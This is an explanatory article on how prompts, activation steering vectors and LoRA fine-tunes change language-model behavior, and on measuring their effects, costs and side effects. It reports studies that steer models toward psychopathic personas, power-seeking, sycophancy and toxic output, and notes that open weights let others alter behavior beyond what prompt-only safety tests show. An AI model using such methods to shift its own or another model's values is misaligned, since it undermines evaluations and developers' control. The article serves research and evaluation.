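# Comparing how far prompts, activation steering and small fine-tunes can change a language model's behavior

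## What prompts, steering vectors and small fine-tunes change

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts how it continues. After its developer has trained it, people can change its behavior in three main ways. Prompting changes the text the model reads. Activation steering changes numbers the model computes while it runs. Fine-tuning trains the model a little further, which changes the stored numbers that define it.

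Prompts, steering vectors and small fine-tunes can all push a model toward the same behavior, but few people have measured how much of one has the same effect as a given amount of another. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning.

### From text to answer

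In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, to answer Yes or No to whether it would say things like "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". A psychopathic persona would answer Yes to this statement, but by default the model gives that answer a low probability.

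The model receives the request as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and sends these lists, called activations, through a stack of layers. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) uses a typical seven-billion-parameter model for its estimates, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Each layer computes a correction to every list, adds it, and passes the result on. Within a layer, attention lets each token's list draw on those of earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP works on each list separately.

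The layers compute the corrections by multiplying activations by the weights, which are large tables of numbers. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every request. Activations exist only while a request runs, and they depend on its text.

After the last layer the model turns the list at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A score s becomes a probability: e^s divided by the sum of e^s over the whole vocabulary. Yes might end up with 3% and No with 96%. (The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds between the answers, which is often a better scale for comparison than percentages.)

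A prompt changes the model's input by adding or replacing tokens. The weights stay the same, but attention carries information from the new tokens to later positions and changes the activations there. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a programmer adds to the activations at one chosen layer, which changes the input to every later layer. The tokens and weights stay the same. A fine-tune changes the weights, so the same tokens produce different activations.

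All three therefore affect the answer through the activations. Earlier experiments found that worked examples in a prompt shift the activations in nearly the same direction whatever question follows. Skianis and Likas (2026) build on these experiments in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. Adding the shift from the examples to a run without them reproduces much of their effect. But a prompt does more than a fixed vector can. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) models prompts as a kind of steering and finds that common steering methods don't faithfully reproduce what prompts do, because a prompt shifts the activations more at some tokens than at others. Estimating a separate strength for each token improved steering, but plain prompting still did better on complex instructions.

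### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions about a behavior and made two copies of each, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and one ending in the letter of its opposite. One question proposed to make the model speak in more slang and asked whether it consented. They ran the model on both copies, recorded the activations at one layer at the position of the answer letter, subtracted one from the other, and averaged over all the pairs:

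v = average of [ a(question, wanted answer) − a(question, opposite answer) ]

Subtraction cancels whatever the two copies have in common, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. To steer, they added m·v to the activations at every token after the user's prompt, where m is the steering strength. A positive m pushes the model toward the behavior, and a negative m pushes it away. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still builds its vectors this way, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses the method as the baseline for making models less sycophantic, or less prone to agree with whatever the user believes.

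The effect of a steering vector depends a good deal on the layer where researchers add it, and they find a good layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues chose layer 13 for the smaller Llama 2 model. Bigelow and colleagues found one layer that worked best in each of their models: 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B.

What the vector contains depends on the choice of contrasting texts. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out that if one set of texts ends in an agreeing answer and the other in a disagreeing one, the difference may mix agreement with the representation of the answer itself. It therefore holds the answer fixed and varies only whether the user has stated a belief. The test questions used by Bigelow and colleagues partly guard against this problem. The persona's answer is Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half, so a vector that merely favored the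 word Yes would gain on one half what it lost on the other.

Steering also works only within a limited range of strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, persona answers changed smoothly at strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Far outside that range, the probability of a persona answer moved toward 50% (chance), even with a great many examples in the prompt. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar pattern in free text across 50 behaviors. As strength increased, the trait peaked at a low to moderate strength and then faded, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. With the same Llama model, steering matched prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 on a 100-point scale) but did far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which takes biographical knowledge. Some behaviors may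 have no usable steering direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports this for giving in when a user pushes back.

Steering strength has no common unit, so a strength of 2 in one paper can't be compared with a strength of 2 in another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* scales every vector to length one before multiplying it by the strength. Panickssery and colleagues scaled their vectors to a common length across behaviors, and Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20.

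### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning uses example inputs paired with the desired outputs. It computes which way to move each weight to make those outputs more likely, moves the weights slightly, and repeats. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each task produces a new model as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, that meant another 350 gigabytes per task.

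Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much smaller way to write down the change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. For an input x the layer now computes

h = W₀x + (α/r)·BAx

where r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that sets the scale. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The saving is easy to work out. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, and at rank 8 its B and A hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4%. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only two kinds of attention matrix to adapt, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Once training ends, an engineer can add BA into W₀, after which the model runs at its original speed, and can subtract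 it again later. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the method in the same terms five years on.

A fine-tune can be small because it uses few examples, trains few parameters, or both. Training few parameters can still change many weights. Skianis and Likas trained about 5,800 parameters to make a rank-1 update to one matrix of a model with 494 million parameters, and the update changed 4.4 million weights.

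### One behavior, three interventions

Bigelow and colleagues used prompts to change the model's answer to the persona question by placing up to 128 other questions before it, each with the answer that fits the persona. As the number of examples grew, the probability of a fitting answer hardly rose at first, then climbed steeply, then flattened out near 100%. Increasing the steering strength at layer 12 produced a similar S-shaped curve, and with a positive vector the model needed fewer examples to reach the steep part. They did no fine-tuning. A fine-tune for this behavior would train the model on the same questions and answers until it gave the persona's answer without any examples in the prompt.

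Panickssery and colleagues tried all three methods on a closely related behavior, consenting to proposed changes like the one about slang. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probability of the consenting answer was initially 0.57. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) raised it to 0.79, a steering vector at strength 1 raised it to 0.83, and the two together raised it to 0.93.

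Their fine-tuning figures come from the 7-billion-parameter model, where GPT-4 rated free-text answers on a ten-point scale. The rating rose from 2.82 to 4.70 with the vector, to 6.49 with fine-tuning and to 7.28 with both. This result can't be combined with the comparison of steering and prompting to rank fine-tuning above steering and steering above prompting, because the model, the scale and the kind of answer all differ. The team also did not tune the settings of the fine-tune or search widely for a better prompt.

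The ranking of the methods also depends on the behavior. The same kind of fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers, when meant to increase sycophancy, lowered the sycophancy rating of free-text answers from 0.58 to zero, while the steering vector raised it to 1.26.

### Practical differences

| | Prompt | Steering vector | Small fine-tune (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Any interface that accepts text | Read and write access to activations, which usually means having the weights | The weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service |
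| Persistence | As long as the text stays in the context | As long as the running code adds the vector | Until someone removes the update |
| Reversibility | Delete the text | Stop adding the vector | Subtract or unload BA |
| Cost per use | Grows with length; 100 tokens take about 2.5% of the memory for a 4,096-token context | One addition per token; about 0.02% of the same memory | None after merging; about 0.4% for a separate rank-8 update at one layer |
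| Continuous strength | No, it moves in steps of words or examples | Yes, within a limited range | Partly, through training steps or a factor on BA |

The memory figures are Wu's estimates, and Wu concludes from them that steering's reputation for efficiency is mostly undeserved, since a short prompt adds very little memory use in a long context. That holds for an instruction of a sentence or two. But if each worked example takes forty tokens, 128 of them take more than 5,000, and the model has to process them again on every request unless the system stores the processed prompt.

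Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for a wider comparison: reliability, generalization, specificity (whether other behaviors stay the same), compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability, usability and reversibility. Based on published results, they rate prompts well on every criterion except reliability, generalization and specificity, where the evidence is mixed. LoRA scores well on reliability and generalization but poorly on usability, because it needs training infrastructure. Vectors made by subtraction score well on specificity and need little data, but their ratings for generalization are mixed. Full fine-tuning scores poorly on reversibility, though anyone who kept a copy of the original weights can reload it.

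They call the ratings indicative. Steering's good mark for specificity, for example, rests largely on tests at low strength. Averaged over all of Bas and Novak's trials, steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question, against about 80 for prompted ones. Specificity seems to depend on the strength used as well as the method, so a single mark for the method leaves out most of what a user would want to know.

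### Behavioral leverage

"Behavioral leverage" is a convenient name for how much an intervention changes a particular behavior per unit of a given resource, at a given level of side effects. It is a description, not an established metric, and it has no meaning until someone specifies the behavior, the resource and the side effects.

The consent vector, for example, took Panickssery and colleagues less than five minutes to build on one graphics processor (GPU), while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. The vector raised consent by 26 percentage points at strength 1 but lowered it by only 12 at strength −1. In a separate test at the neighboring layer, the average probability of a correct answer on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, was 0.63 without steering, 0.64 at strength 1 and 0.59 at strength −1.

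Much of the interest in leverage concerns latent abilities, which a model has but does not display by default. Getting a model to display them is called elicitation. For example, Skianis and Likas tested a small Qwen model on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. With a bare prompt that never named the task, the model scored between 0 and 3%, mostly because it copied the input. It averaged 89% with sixteen examples in the prompt, and 88% with no examples in the prompt after LoRA training on the same sixteen. Sixteen capitals cannot teach a model the capitals of other countries, so that knowledge must already have been in the model.

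Three groups would use a common scale. People who elicit abilities want the easiest intervention that brings out everything a model can do. People who test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, need to know how much higher the model would have scored under a stronger method, because a decision about risk may depend on the score. The third group has to judge what others could do with a model once its weights are released. Anyone who downloads the weights can steer and fine-tune the model as well as prompt it, so tests that used only prompts may be a poor guide to how much a stranger with a few examples and a single GPU could change its behavior.

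## Choosing what to measure

To compare a prompt with a steering vector or a fine-tune, an experimenter needs to measure how far the intervention moved the behavior, what resources it used, and how much it damaged other behavior. Leaving one out can change which method looks best. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), for instance, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and prompted ones about 88, so scores for the target trait alone would have made steering look better than it was.

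### The size of the shift

Suppose one intervention raises the probability of a behavior from 2% to 20%, and another raises it from 50% to 68%. Both gain 18 percentage points. But the first makes the odds about twelve times higher (from 1:49 to 1:4), while the second only about doubles them. The log-odds shift captures the difference:

shift = log( p₁/(1 − p₁) ) − log( p₀/(1 − p₀) )

Here p₀ is the probability before the intervention, p₁ is the probability after it, and the logarithms are natural. The shifts are about 2.5 and 0.75.

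An intervention that adds 1 to the difference between two answers' scores raises the probability of the answer it promotes from 50% to 73%, or from 2% to 5%. The score difference changes by the same amount in both cases, but the gain in percentage points depends on the starting probability.

In the consent experiment of Panickssery and colleagues, the system prompt raised the initial 57% by 22 points and the steering vector raised it by 26. Adding both gains to 57% gives an impossible 105%. In log-odds, the gains are 1.04 and 1.30, and adding those predicts 93%, which is what the team measured with both together. The match is partly luck, since the log-odds of an average probability differ from the average of the log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. They fitted a model in which the effects of examples and steering strength add in log-odds, and its predictions for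 held-out steering strengths correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities.

Log-odds have drawbacks too. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, nearly as much as moving from 2% to 20%, though few users would notice the first change. If a behavior appears in none of 50 sampled answers, its estimated log-odds are minus infinity, so reading the probability from the model's scores is better where possible. Estimating how many harmful answers a million users would receive also requires plain probabilities. Reporting p₀ and p₁ lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

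p₀ has to come from the untouched model. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) makes this point because models often show a behavior before anyone intervenes. It also objects to measures that fit only one behavior, such as counting words like "bride" and "honeymoon" to see whether a model has been steered toward weddings. Nobody can compare a count of wedding words with a rate of refusals.

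### Whether the score follows the behavior

A multiple-choice score can rise because steering favors a particular letter rather than the meaning assigned to it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about social norms, where A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With the original letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its opposite by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, the old target letter still gained between 3.00 and 4.13 over the old opposite letter. The answer with the target meaning gained at most 2.18 over its opposite, and under two of the assignments it fell relative to its opposite.

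So on this dataset the vector mostly pushed the model toward a particular letter, regardless of the answer's meaning. On another dataset, which has judgments about whether actions are bad, OK or good, the effect followed the meaning. Because the result varies, every multiple-choice result is worth rescoring with the letters shuffled, which takes no new training.

Free text avoids the letters but needs a judge, usually another language model. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) found an odd early spike in the curve for the concept "evil" and traced it to their judge, which counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. The spike became much smaller when they added examples of what not to count to the judge's instructions.

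Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests of the same steering vector can lead to different conclusions. If the concern is what a model writes to users, the conclusion should be based on the open-ended test.

### Which cost to count

There are at least six candidates, and each answers a different question.

| Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Examples | How much data does someone have to collect? |
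| Tokens | How much does each request cost to run? |
| Parameters | How many numbers does someone have to train and store? |
| Bits | How much information does the intervention add? (program length) |
| Training compute | Who can afford to make it? (also the unit of compute-equivalent gain) |
| Access | Who is able to do it at all? |

Access is more a requirement than a quantity to measure, because a method is useless to someone who can't apply it. A long prompt uses extra tokens on every request, so how it compares with a fine-tune depends on how many requests the model will serve.

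Parameters are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to how much a method changes behavior. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a steering vector has one-sixteenth as many parameters as a rank-8 LoRA and 1/4,096 as many as an update to the whole matrix. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three forms on the psychopathy questions with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google. A vector made by subtraction gave the persona's answer 53% of the time, barely above the untouched model's 50%. Trained vectors of the same size gave it 97% to 99% of the time. Updating the whole matrix raised this to 100%, so using thousands of times more parameters added at most three points, while training the vector instead of making it by subtraction added more than forty.

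Comparisons of how much data each method needs should also report the absolute size of each method's effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of its full effect each method keeps when it has less data. Vectors made by subtraction kept a relatively large share with only a few examples, while LoRA needed more examples. But the full effect of subtraction was much smaller, and a method can look data-efficient because it had little effect to lose.

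### Damage to other behavior

One way to handle damage is to set a limit on it and measure how much each method shifts behavior within that limit. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for steering vectors on seven behaviors and four models of seven or eight billion parameters. Raj first chose a layer by its effect on the behavior alone, then chose the strength at that layer with the largest effect that kept losses within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge for science questions, and HellaSwag for everyday situations). Raj used the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval as the estimate of each loss, then tested the chosen layer and strength on new questions without further adjustment.

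Only 37.5% of the nonzero settings passed again on both behavior and capability at the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points. The behavioral gains were consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the first and second tests, so the inconsistency came mostly from the estimates of capability loss. This is expected with 1,500 questions. If steering changes 5% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the 95% interval on the change in accuracy is about ±1.1 points, which is about as large as the 1-point limit.

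A damage limit covers only the abilities the experimenter tests, so settings within the limit could still harm abilities that the three benchmarks don't measure.

Yang and colleagues measured side effects more broadly, using eleven measures that included fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals. They compared 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than their better prompting method without also doing more damage on average. The average weights all eleven measures equally, and the methods rank differently on different measures, so someone who cares mainly about refusals might reach a different conclusion.

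A few of their results for the smaller model show why shift and damage should be considered together. All three scores range from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unmodified model on English prompts.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned steering, strength varies by token) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
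| Vector made by subtraction | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

LoRA gained 13% more than the prompt but lost almost three times as much relevance. The prompt ranks third of the four by gain alone.

Some side effects don't show up as failures on any benchmark. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about fifty behaviors each and had a judge score all the answers on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

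The effects often ran in only one direction. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Similarity between vectors is therefore a poor substitute for measurement, and it explained at most 23% of the variation. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse. This pattern is a reasonable choice if only one extra check is possible.

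### Dose-response curves and exchange rates

Testing each method at only one setting makes two methods hard to compare if one has more effect but also does more damage. A dose-response curve avoids this problem by plotting the behavior against the amount of the intervention, such as the number of examples or the steering strength.

To get an exchange rate from two such curves, a researcher chooses a level of the behavior, draws a horizontal line there, and reads off the dose at which each curve crosses it. Those two doses are equivalent for that model, behavior and starting point. A vertical reading, which compares the effects of "one unit" of each, means little because nobody has defined a unit of steering that corresponds to an example.

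The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted gives an exchange rate directly:

log-odds of the behavior = a·m + b + γ·Nᶜ

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, b is the starting point, and a, γ and c are constants fitted to the data. A strength m and a number of examples N are equivalent when a·m = γ·Nᶜ. Because c is below 1, each extra example adds less than the one before. If c were 0.5, matching twice the steering strength would take four times as many examples. So a claim like "one unit of strength is worth ten examples" holds only at one point on the curve, and anyone making it has to state the level.

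An exchange rate also needs each method's ceiling, the most that method achieves at any dose. If Bas and Novak's scores for imitating public figures, 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with prompts, are the ceilings, then both methods can reach 40 and an exchange rate exists there, but no amount of steering can match a prompt that scores 80. Anyone who saw only the rate at 40 might assume that a stronger vector would reach 80 too. The useful ceiling is usually the highest score within a stated damage limit, which can be much lower than the highest score at any dose.

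Steering curves can also rise and then fall, so a horizontal line may cross one at two doses. The smaller dose is normally better to report because it does less damage.

The shape of a curve depends on what the experimenter counts as the dose. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) compared two ways of increasing the strength of the same method and measured how far the model's internal representations moved. Raising the scaling factor had almost its full effect at once, while increasing the number of steered layers gave a smooth rise. Relabeling the axis changes how steep a curve looks but not which setting matches which number of examples, which is a good reason to report exchange rates as pairs of complete settings.

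For steering, Raj suggests measuring the dose as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer. A dose of 0.1 then means that the added vector is one-tenth as long as the average activation. This makes doses easier to compare across models, though two equal doses can still have very different effects.

### Why strength and damage grow at different rates

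Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what steering should do in a simplified model, where each concept is a separate set of tokens and training has been perfect. If p(z) is the probability of token z without steering, its probability at strength m is

p(z)·exp(m·M(z)) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

M(z) measures how strongly the token z is associated with the concept. It is the average log-probability of z after texts that show the concept, minus the average after texts that don't.

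The log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with m, with a slope equal to the difference in their M, which agrees with the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. As m increases, the probability of most single tokens rises and then falls, because tokens with a higher M eventually displace them. The probability of the whole concept rises along an S-shaped curve.

Damage to the model's overall quality varies differently with steering strength, m. The usual measure of quality is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model predicts real text better. When m is near zero, steering raises cross-entropy by about k·m², where k is half the average variance of M. There is no linear term because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero.

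When a steering vector's strength is small, halving it halves the log-odds shift but cuts the damage to a quarter. The shift per unit of damage therefore grows without limit as the strength approaches zero, so any vector can look efficient if it is applied weakly enough. A fair comparison of behavioral leverage has to hold either the damage or the shift constant.

At very large steering strengths, a real model's output stops depending on the prompt. The model rescales its activations before it computes the final scores, so when the steering vector is much larger than everything else, only its direction affects the output. Increasing the strength further does little more damage, but the model is already useless by that point.

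Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on twelve concepts and eleven models of up to eight billion parameters. Using a million tokens of web text, they found the U-shaped damage curve and the plateau throughout. The S-shaped rise was less reliable; they describe it as true more often than false, with the worst results when they steered early layers. They also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. This is compatible with the theory, which concerns the average loss over all text and allows the score on a single benchmark to rise.

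### Preference and utility in log-odds

Xu and colleagues measure the shift and the damage on the same scale. They treat steering vectors, LoRA and direct updates to one layer's weights as versions of the same operation, each with a strength m that can be adjusted after training. They pair each question q with two written answers, A₊ showing the target concept and A₋ showing its opposite. If q asks for a short restaurant review, A₊ might praise the food and A₋ might complain about it.

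They then assume that the probability of each answer is the product of two parts. Utility, P(u), is the probability that the model does the task properly at all. Preference is the probability that it then leans toward one side or the other:

P(A₊) = P(u)·P(+)  and  P(A₋) = P(u)·P(−),  with P(+) + P(−) = 1

Dividing one equation by the other removes the utility, and adding them removes the preference. With the loss L = −log P(A) for each answer, this gives

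preference log-odds = log( P(A₊)/P(A₋) ) = L₋ − L₊

utility log-odds = log( (e^(−L₊) + e^(−L₋)) / (1 − e^(−L₊) − e^(−L₋)) )

If a model answers Yes with probability 3% and No with 96%, and Yes fits the persona, its preference log-odds are −3.5. Its utility log-odds are 4.6, because it gives one of the two expected answers 99% of the time. If steering changes both probabilities to 45%, the preference log-odds rise by 3.5 to zero, and the utility log-odds fall to 2.2 because one answer in ten is now something else.

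The team intervened at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the Yes-or-No psychopathy questions, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. They trained each form of intervention with two objectives and also included a vector made by subtraction.

The curves had similar shapes across all the methods. At small strengths, the preference log-odds rose in a nearly straight line, then went through a transition and flattened out. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as the strength grew in either direction, and settled at a low level. In some cases it rose slightly before it fell.

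Their explanation is that a model can only make sense of activations in the region where training normally puts them, and a strong push takes them outside it. They represent this with a decay factor D(m), which falls as the strength moves away from its best value m₀:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

(L is a constant that sets the width of the curve, not a loss.) Preference log-odds then follow (a·m + k)·D(m) + b, and utility log-odds follow the same formula without the a·m term. Both curves fit very closely, with average R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) between 0.94 and 0.99 for preference and between 0.98 and 0.99 for utility.

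### How far to trust these measurements

The close fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the formulas are flexible enough to fit most smooth humps and S-shapes, whatever mechanism inside the model produces them. D(m) has separate constants for positive and negative strengths, so the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters and the utility curve has eight.

A harder test is whether a curve fitted to the training questions predicts the results on new ones. For steering vectors it mostly did, with an average R² for preference between 0.53 and 0.88. For direct weight updates it often failed. On the AxBench concepts, all four of their R² scores were negative, which means the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average, and the lowest was −12.03. The test sets had only eight questions per concept, but steering vectors scored between 0.65 and 0.80 on the same questions.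 The weight updates had probably learned the particular training answers to some extent, so their effect on those questions overstated their effect elsewhere. Dose-response curves for fine-tunes should therefore be measured on questions left out of training.

The fits also can't confirm that preference and utility are independent. Any two answer probabilities that add up to less than 1 can be split into utility, which is their sum, and preference, which is each one's share of that sum. No measurement could contradict this split, so it is a definition rather than a finding. Testing independence would require a separate measure of competence, to see whether it stays constant when preference changes.

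The name "utility" is also too broad for a measure of how likely the model is to produce two particular texts. Utility would fall if steering made the model write a different but excellent restaurant review, yet it could stay the same if the model lost the ability to multiply. For long answers, only the change from the untouched model is informative, because the absolute value is very low even when the answers are good. A 20-token review whose tokens each have a probability of 40% has a total probability of about one in a hundred million, and a pair of such reviews gives utility log-odds of about −18.

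Xu and colleagues sometimes use the average loss per token to correct for length, but this can make their formula undefined. If both answers have an average loss of 0.5, the two terms are about 0.61 each and add up to about 1.21, so the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. Preference doesn't have this problem, so researchers can safely normalize it for length and measure damage with ordinary benchmarks.

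### Scoring a prompt on the same scale

Xu and colleagues leave prompts out of their experiments, since prompts have no strength m to increase. But the two log-odds formulas don't depend on how the model was changed. We can score a prompt by placing its text t in front of the question, computing the probabilities of the same two answers given t and q, and subtracting the values without t. Bigelow and colleagues have already done this, in effect, for preference on Yes-or-No questions, with the number of examples as the dose.

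Utility needs more care because it can rise without the model becoming more competent. If every example in the prompt ends in Yes or No, the model learns to answer that way, and its utility rises. A control prompt with the same number of questions and the same format, but with answers that favor neither side, would help. The difference between the two prompts' results is then the effect of the persona.

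A prompt has no natural strength setting, so each wording gives a single result rather than a curve of effect against strength. The experimenter can try many wordings and use the best result to estimate the largest effect prompting can have, but this estimate is a lower bound because a better wording may exist. The benchmarks that measure damage have to run with the prompt in place, just as they would run with the steering vector or LoRA update switched on.

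## Running a fair side-by-side test

After choosing the measures, an experimenter can run a fair test in seven steps: fix the behavior and its scorer, give every method the same data, give each the same tuning budget, test each at a range of doses, compare the methods at equal coherence, repeat the test over seeds and held-out prompts, and report whole curves. Skipping a step tends to produce a recognizable error, and most of these errors appear in published comparisons.

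### Behavior, scorer and data

In a fair test, the experimenter chooses the behavior and the scorer before seeing any answers, because choosing them afterward can unintentionally favor one method. The methods can also end up with different targets. If a prompt asks for confidence but the steering vector comes from boastful answers, the prompt will probably win on a measure of confidence and the vector on a measure of boastfulness, which is a sign that the test had no single target.

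When a language model scores the answers, a sample of human ratings is a useful check. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) had 23 people rate 296 answers from four steering methods and an unsteered model. The people ranked the five in the same order as the model judge, which supports the ranking, but the judge was stricter about fluency. A rule such as "fluency must be at least 85%" therefore accepts different answers depending on whether people or the model rate them.

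A method trained on more data than the others can gain a lead that disappears when every method gets the smaller set. The mix of examples also matters. For ten concepts, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the training examples from a single topic. They then built a simple vector by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for the concept. This vector pointed almost the same way as the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction), and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. Their own method, which removes directions that other concepts share, scored 0.543 on the same skewed data. The skewed data made the gap between the two methods nearly five times as large as it was with balanced data, when they were about 0.05 apart.

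Prompts complicate this step because a written description of the behavior is also data. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, trained vectors and fine-tunes on up to 144 examples per concept, but had a language model write each prompt from the concept alone. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, came closer to equal data by including in one of their prompts three examples from the set they used to build their vectors.

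### Tuning and dose

A method's score partly reflects how hard someone searched for good settings. Three papers test a single steering vector trained to make the wanted answers more likely, using the same 500 concepts and the same layer of Gemma-2-9B. The vector scored 0.024 out of 2 in AxBench and 0.633 in *Steer Like the LLM*. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied the strength during training, tried 72 combinations of settings, and got 0.788. LoRA scored 0.602 in AxBench, so it looks far better or clearly worse than a trained vector, depending on which paper's vector score is used.

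Prompts should get the same tuning budget as trained methods, for instance by trying as many wordings as there are training runs. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave each trained method 72 runs on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on the larger Gemma 3 models. Those runs searched only over training settings, so if prompting wins a test like this, it does so with less tuning than the trained methods received.

The test should also cover several steering strengths, because testing only one can make a working method look useless. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered a Llama model with eight billion parameters toward toxic summaries and saw no effect until the strength reached 2. The best strength also depends on the data. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples peaked at low strengths, while vectors built from more examples kept improving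 at higher ones. An experimenter who changes the amount of data therefore has to sweep the strength again, and has to widen the range if the best result falls at the end of it.

AxBench tested every steering method at 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, using five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. Scoring on separate instructions keeps the choice of strength from inflating the result. If all 14 strengths were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-looking one would still appear about 1.7 standard errors better than it really was. AxBench ran no matching sweep for prompts or fine-tunes, which got one answer per instruction. An experimenter could vary their strength too, for example by changing the number of examples in a prompt, the number of training steps, or a scaling factor on the finished LoRA update.

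### Equal coherence

Strong steering can produce a high trait score in text that no longer makes much sense. *Steer Like the LLM* therefore compares methods at the same coherence. For each steering method, it finds one strength that puts coherence slightly above the target and one that puts it slightly below, then interpolates between their trait scores to estimate the score at the target. The table shows averages for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in Qwen2.5-7B, on a 100-point scale.

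| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at the prompt's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Vector made by subtraction | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Learned vector at one layer, strength varies by token | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| A-PSR (the same idea at every layer) | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | | 71.6 |

At a coherence of 80, all three steering methods beat the prompt's 71.6. But the prompt's answers had a coherence above 80, and when the methods are compared at the prompt's coherence, only A-PSR still beats it.

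Xenos and colleagues instead set a minimum for quality, reporting the strongest effect that kept both fluency and adherence to the request above 85%. A minimum is easier to apply but favors methods with adjustable strength. The experimenter can increase the steering strength until the text barely passes, while the prompt's coherence is fixed, often well above the minimum.

### Repeats and whole curves

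A single run can win by luck. One sign of this is that scores differ as much between seeds as between methods. A trained method can also memorize its training prompts, and a sign of that is a lower score on new prompts. Seeds should vary both the choice of training examples and the sampling of answers. AxBench's averages are fairly steady because they cover 2,500 scored answers per method and layer, but the score for any single concept is based on only five answers.

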